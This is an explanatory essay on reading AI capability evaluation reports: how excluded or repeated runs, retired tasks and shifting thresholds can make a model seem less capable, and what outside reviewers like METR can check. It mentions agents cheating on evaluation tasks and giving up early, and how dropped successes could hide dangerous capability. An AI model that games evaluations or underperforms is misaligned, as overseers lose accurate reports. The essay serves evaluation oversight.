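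Readers should then compare the list of tasks with the list in the evaluator's previous report. Evaluators have good reasons to retire a task, for example because its answer has leaked or every new model solves it, but removing tasks can make a new model look weaker than it is. Suppose an older model solved 12 of 30 tasks, or 40%, and a newer one solves 7 of the 25 that remain, or 28%. If the older model's 12 included all five retired tasks, it would also score 7 out of 25 on the remaining tasks, and the apparent decline would disappear.

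Thresholds can also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes that include updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A model that is "below the threshold" in two successive reports may have been compared with two different thresholds.

Evaluators may mention dropped or repeated runs only in a passing phrase. "Completed runs" suggests that the evaluator dropped runs that crashed, and "best of three" means that the evaluator kept the highest of three results. If the evaluator names the software used, the reader can look up how it handles errors by default, though the evaluator may have changed that setting.

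It also helps to know whether the exclusions lowered the score. METR's guidelines treat a significant fall as evidence of gaming, but honest corrections can also cause one, so a reader should look for the reason before suspecting anyone. A report without provisional scores may still list why runs were excluded, and those reasons suggest which way the score moved. Excluding runs for cheating or leaked answers mostly removes successes, while excluding them for crashes or missing files mostly removes failures. If the evaluator found a dozen cases of cheating and no faults that hurt the model, the reader should ask whether anyone looked for such faults.

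The most useful check is whether the conclusion would survive if every missing run had succeeded. If s is the success rate among the scored runs, T is the threshold and m is the share of planned runs that are missing, the model stays below the threshold as long as:

m < (T − s) / (1 − s)

In the example, the limit is 5.9%. If the evaluator scored 97 runs, 3% are missing and the highest possible rate is 33%, so the conclusion holds. If the evaluator scored 94, 6% are missing and the rate could be as high as 35%, which reaches the threshold. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone which case applies.

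The same formula shows how much an omission matters when the evaluator gives no count of missing runs. With a success rate of 5% and a threshold of 35%, nearly a third of the planned runs would have to be missing, and all of them would have to be successes, before the model reached the threshold. With a rate of 33%, 3% would be enough. (Chance and undetected errors in the scored runs are separate problems.)

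If a report doesn't mention exclusions, the reader is missing information but doesn't have evidence of misconduct. The evaluator may have lost no runs and not thought to say so, or may have lost many and handled them well. The reader should ask the evaluator how many runs they planned and how many they scored. Until the evaluator answers, the reader should treat the published rate as less certain than it looks, especially if it is near a threshold.

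### Applying the checks to recent system cards

System cards are long, so it makes sense to start with the conclusions that missing successes could overturn. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but concludes that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement.

If OpenAI had mistakenly dropped some successful hacking runs, the models would still be rated High in cybersecurity, and the mistake would matter only if the full results pointed to the next level, Critical. Dropping successful runs on AI research tasks could have kept a model below High in self-improvement, so the run counts for those tasks are the ones to check first.

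METR's evaluation of Sol supports that result less than a reader might assume, because METR ruled out only the higher Critical level and relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores. If OpenAI had excluded runs when calculating those scores, the exclusions would also have affected METR's judgment unless METR had corrected for them.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card". This wording openly limits the claim to the tests that Anthropic chose to include. A reader would have to compare the list of tests with the one in the Mythos 5.1 card to find out whether Anthropic had dropped any.

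Anthropic also concluded that Opus 5.5 lacked the capabilities it calls CB-2, which relate to making novel chemical or biological weapons. One reason was that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A weakness that recurs across many transcripts is safer evidence than a score just below a cut-off, because leaving out a few runs wouldn't hide or create it. The reader still needs to know how many transcripts showed the weakness and how many did not.

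Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 reports a trial in which teams used the model to work on biological scenarios. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes several of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Exclusions could change some of them more easily than others. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants (81%) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If two more people had taken part and their answers were missing, the share would be between 72% and 83%, which is still a clear majority.

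Another result is that no report the teams submitted scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This result is much more sensitive to exclusions because it depends on the highest score. A single excluded report with a score of 7 would make it false, however many others scored 3 or less.

Anthropic added that teams had "significant operational issues", which it attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. These problems resemble the infrastructure failures and broken scaffolds of an automated test. If the affected teams stayed in the results, the trial may understate what the model could do for people with working tools. If Anthropic removed them, readers need to know how many there were. Readers can check the full card for how many teams started and what happened to those whose tools failed.

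Checking whether a conclusion would still hold also requires a stated threshold, T. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but wants the company to clarify what higher number would have changed it. Without T, nobody can calculate how many missing successes would change the conclusion, even if the developer reports every run.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader version of this complaint. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, so Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". This seems right for Cotra's subject, the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Counting runs is easier, and developers could standardise those counts now, even without agreement on how to measure the larger risk.

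### What a reviewer with transcripts can add

A reviewer who can read the transcripts can check whether the evaluator classified each run correctly. METR's elicitation guidelines include a short procedure for this. The reviewer first confirms that every run counted as a failure has a summary of what happened and why the model failed. They then check that the failure was either real or a trade-off, or that at least one of these statements is true:

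- The failure never appeared on the development tasks.
- It was a real failure that the evaluator tried to fix during development, without success.
- It was a trade-off that the evaluator fixed on the development tasks, but the fix did not carry over to the test.
- It remained after the evaluator had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure in development.

It is unclear from the wording whether a failure must be of the right kind and also match one of these statements, or whether either is enough. Requiring both makes more sense. Otherwise, a software bug that first appeared during the test could count against the model, even though the guidelines elsewhere tell evaluators to fix all spurious failures.

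Suppose an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step, and the evaluator explains this in the summary. During development, the evaluator had added an instruction to work faster, which helped on the development tasks but not on the test tasks. The reviewer should accept the failure as genuine. In another run, the agent gives up with most of its tokens unused, and the evaluator attributes this to a lack of skill. The guidelines classify giving up early as spurious, so the reviewer should ask the evaluator to repeat the run or correct it another way.

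This procedure protects well against understating a model's ability by scoring failures carelessly. However, it does not cover runs that the evaluator dropped, because they do not count as failures and so need no summary. A developer who wanted a low score could drop successes without breaking either part of the procedure. The reviewer therefore also needs a list of every run that started, and should read a random sample of the excluded ones.

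The sample of excluded runs can be small. Suppose an evaluator excluded 40 runs, eight of them wrongly, and the reviewer recognises a wrong exclusion on reading it. Reading 10 of the 40 at random gives the reviewer a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and reading 20 gives a 99.8% chance. A reviewer who finds one should read the rest.

In its guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one. This tests the conclusion without the need to settle every dispute about individual runs. If the second team quickly gets a much higher score, the first result was too low, whether because of poor elicitation, bad luck or the wrong exclusions.

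### What developers can keep reviewers from publishing

Outside reviewers often see information they may not publish. METR had received sensitive information about GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI had to approve its post. According to METR, the two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check the post for confidential information and would not judge its safety conclusions. METR reports that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or make any other changes it considered problematic.

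That account is reassuring about this particular post, but METR notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts based on information that had since become public. It still considers it reasonable for developers to review such reports for trade secrets, and it called the evaluation an excellent step forward.

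An approval right makes it hard to interpret what a reviewer leaves out. If METR had found that OpenAI mishandled some excluded runs, and that finding depended on confidential logs, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing it. Readers would then have seen the same report as if there had been no problem. Nothing suggests that this happened with Sol, but readers have to rely on METR's word and on an informal understanding.

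Anthropic's arrangement with METR in the autumn gave readers more information about what was missing. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that this table and its other descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

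A reader of that assessment knows roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning. This is a serious problem here because, as METR explains, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, so a reader who had seen the same evidence might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

In a third arrangement, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the version that appeared in the system card. METR based the assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. Such a reviewer can judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from the scores, but ten days would hardly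 be enough to find out how the developer had treated anomalous runs on 212 benchmarks.

Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it is working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

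Neither reason applies strongly to exclusions. A competitor would learn little about training from knowing that Anthropic planned 60 runs, lost six to crashes and rescored three for cheating. Developers could therefore agree in advance that reviewers may always publish run counts, reasons for exclusion and the worst-case bounds, even if other details are redacted. Reviewers with employee-like access could make the counts more trustworthy by comparing the list of runs with records of the computing the tests used.

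### Is there evidence of deliberate misuse?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer or evaluator excluding runs to make a dangerous model look safe. Developers have a motive to do this, and ordinary discretion would let them, but that doesn't establish that anyone has.

The closest recent example concerns wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

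METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, so the dispute was only about a warning threshold.

In Brinsa's comparison, the public statement left out uncertainty that was directly relevant to a threshold, and outsiders learned of it only because METR had read the private version. An evaluator would give readers the same false sense of precision by reporting a single success rate of 29% against a threshold of 30%, without the range produced by other exclusion rules. Brinsa's comparison doesn't involve excluded runs, however, and the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate.

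A published report cannot rule out deliberate exclusion, even if the developer fills it in completely. Suppose a developer runs 60 attempts, deletes six successes and reports that it planned 54. The report then shows 100% coverage and no exclusions to explain. A dated plan stating the number of runs would expose the change, as would computing records that the developer could not edit.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has manipulated an evaluation by leaving out runs, because the employees and reviewers best placed to notice have signed confidentiality agreements, and an honest evaluation and a manipulated one could produce identical public reports. The lack of cases is also no reason to suspect any particular company.

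Psychologists learned how common questionable exclusions were from an anonymous survey of their peers, not from published papers. A similar survey of people who run capability evaluations would be cheap. It could ask whether they had ever decided to drop or repeat a run after seeing how that would change the score, and whether this raised or lowered the score.
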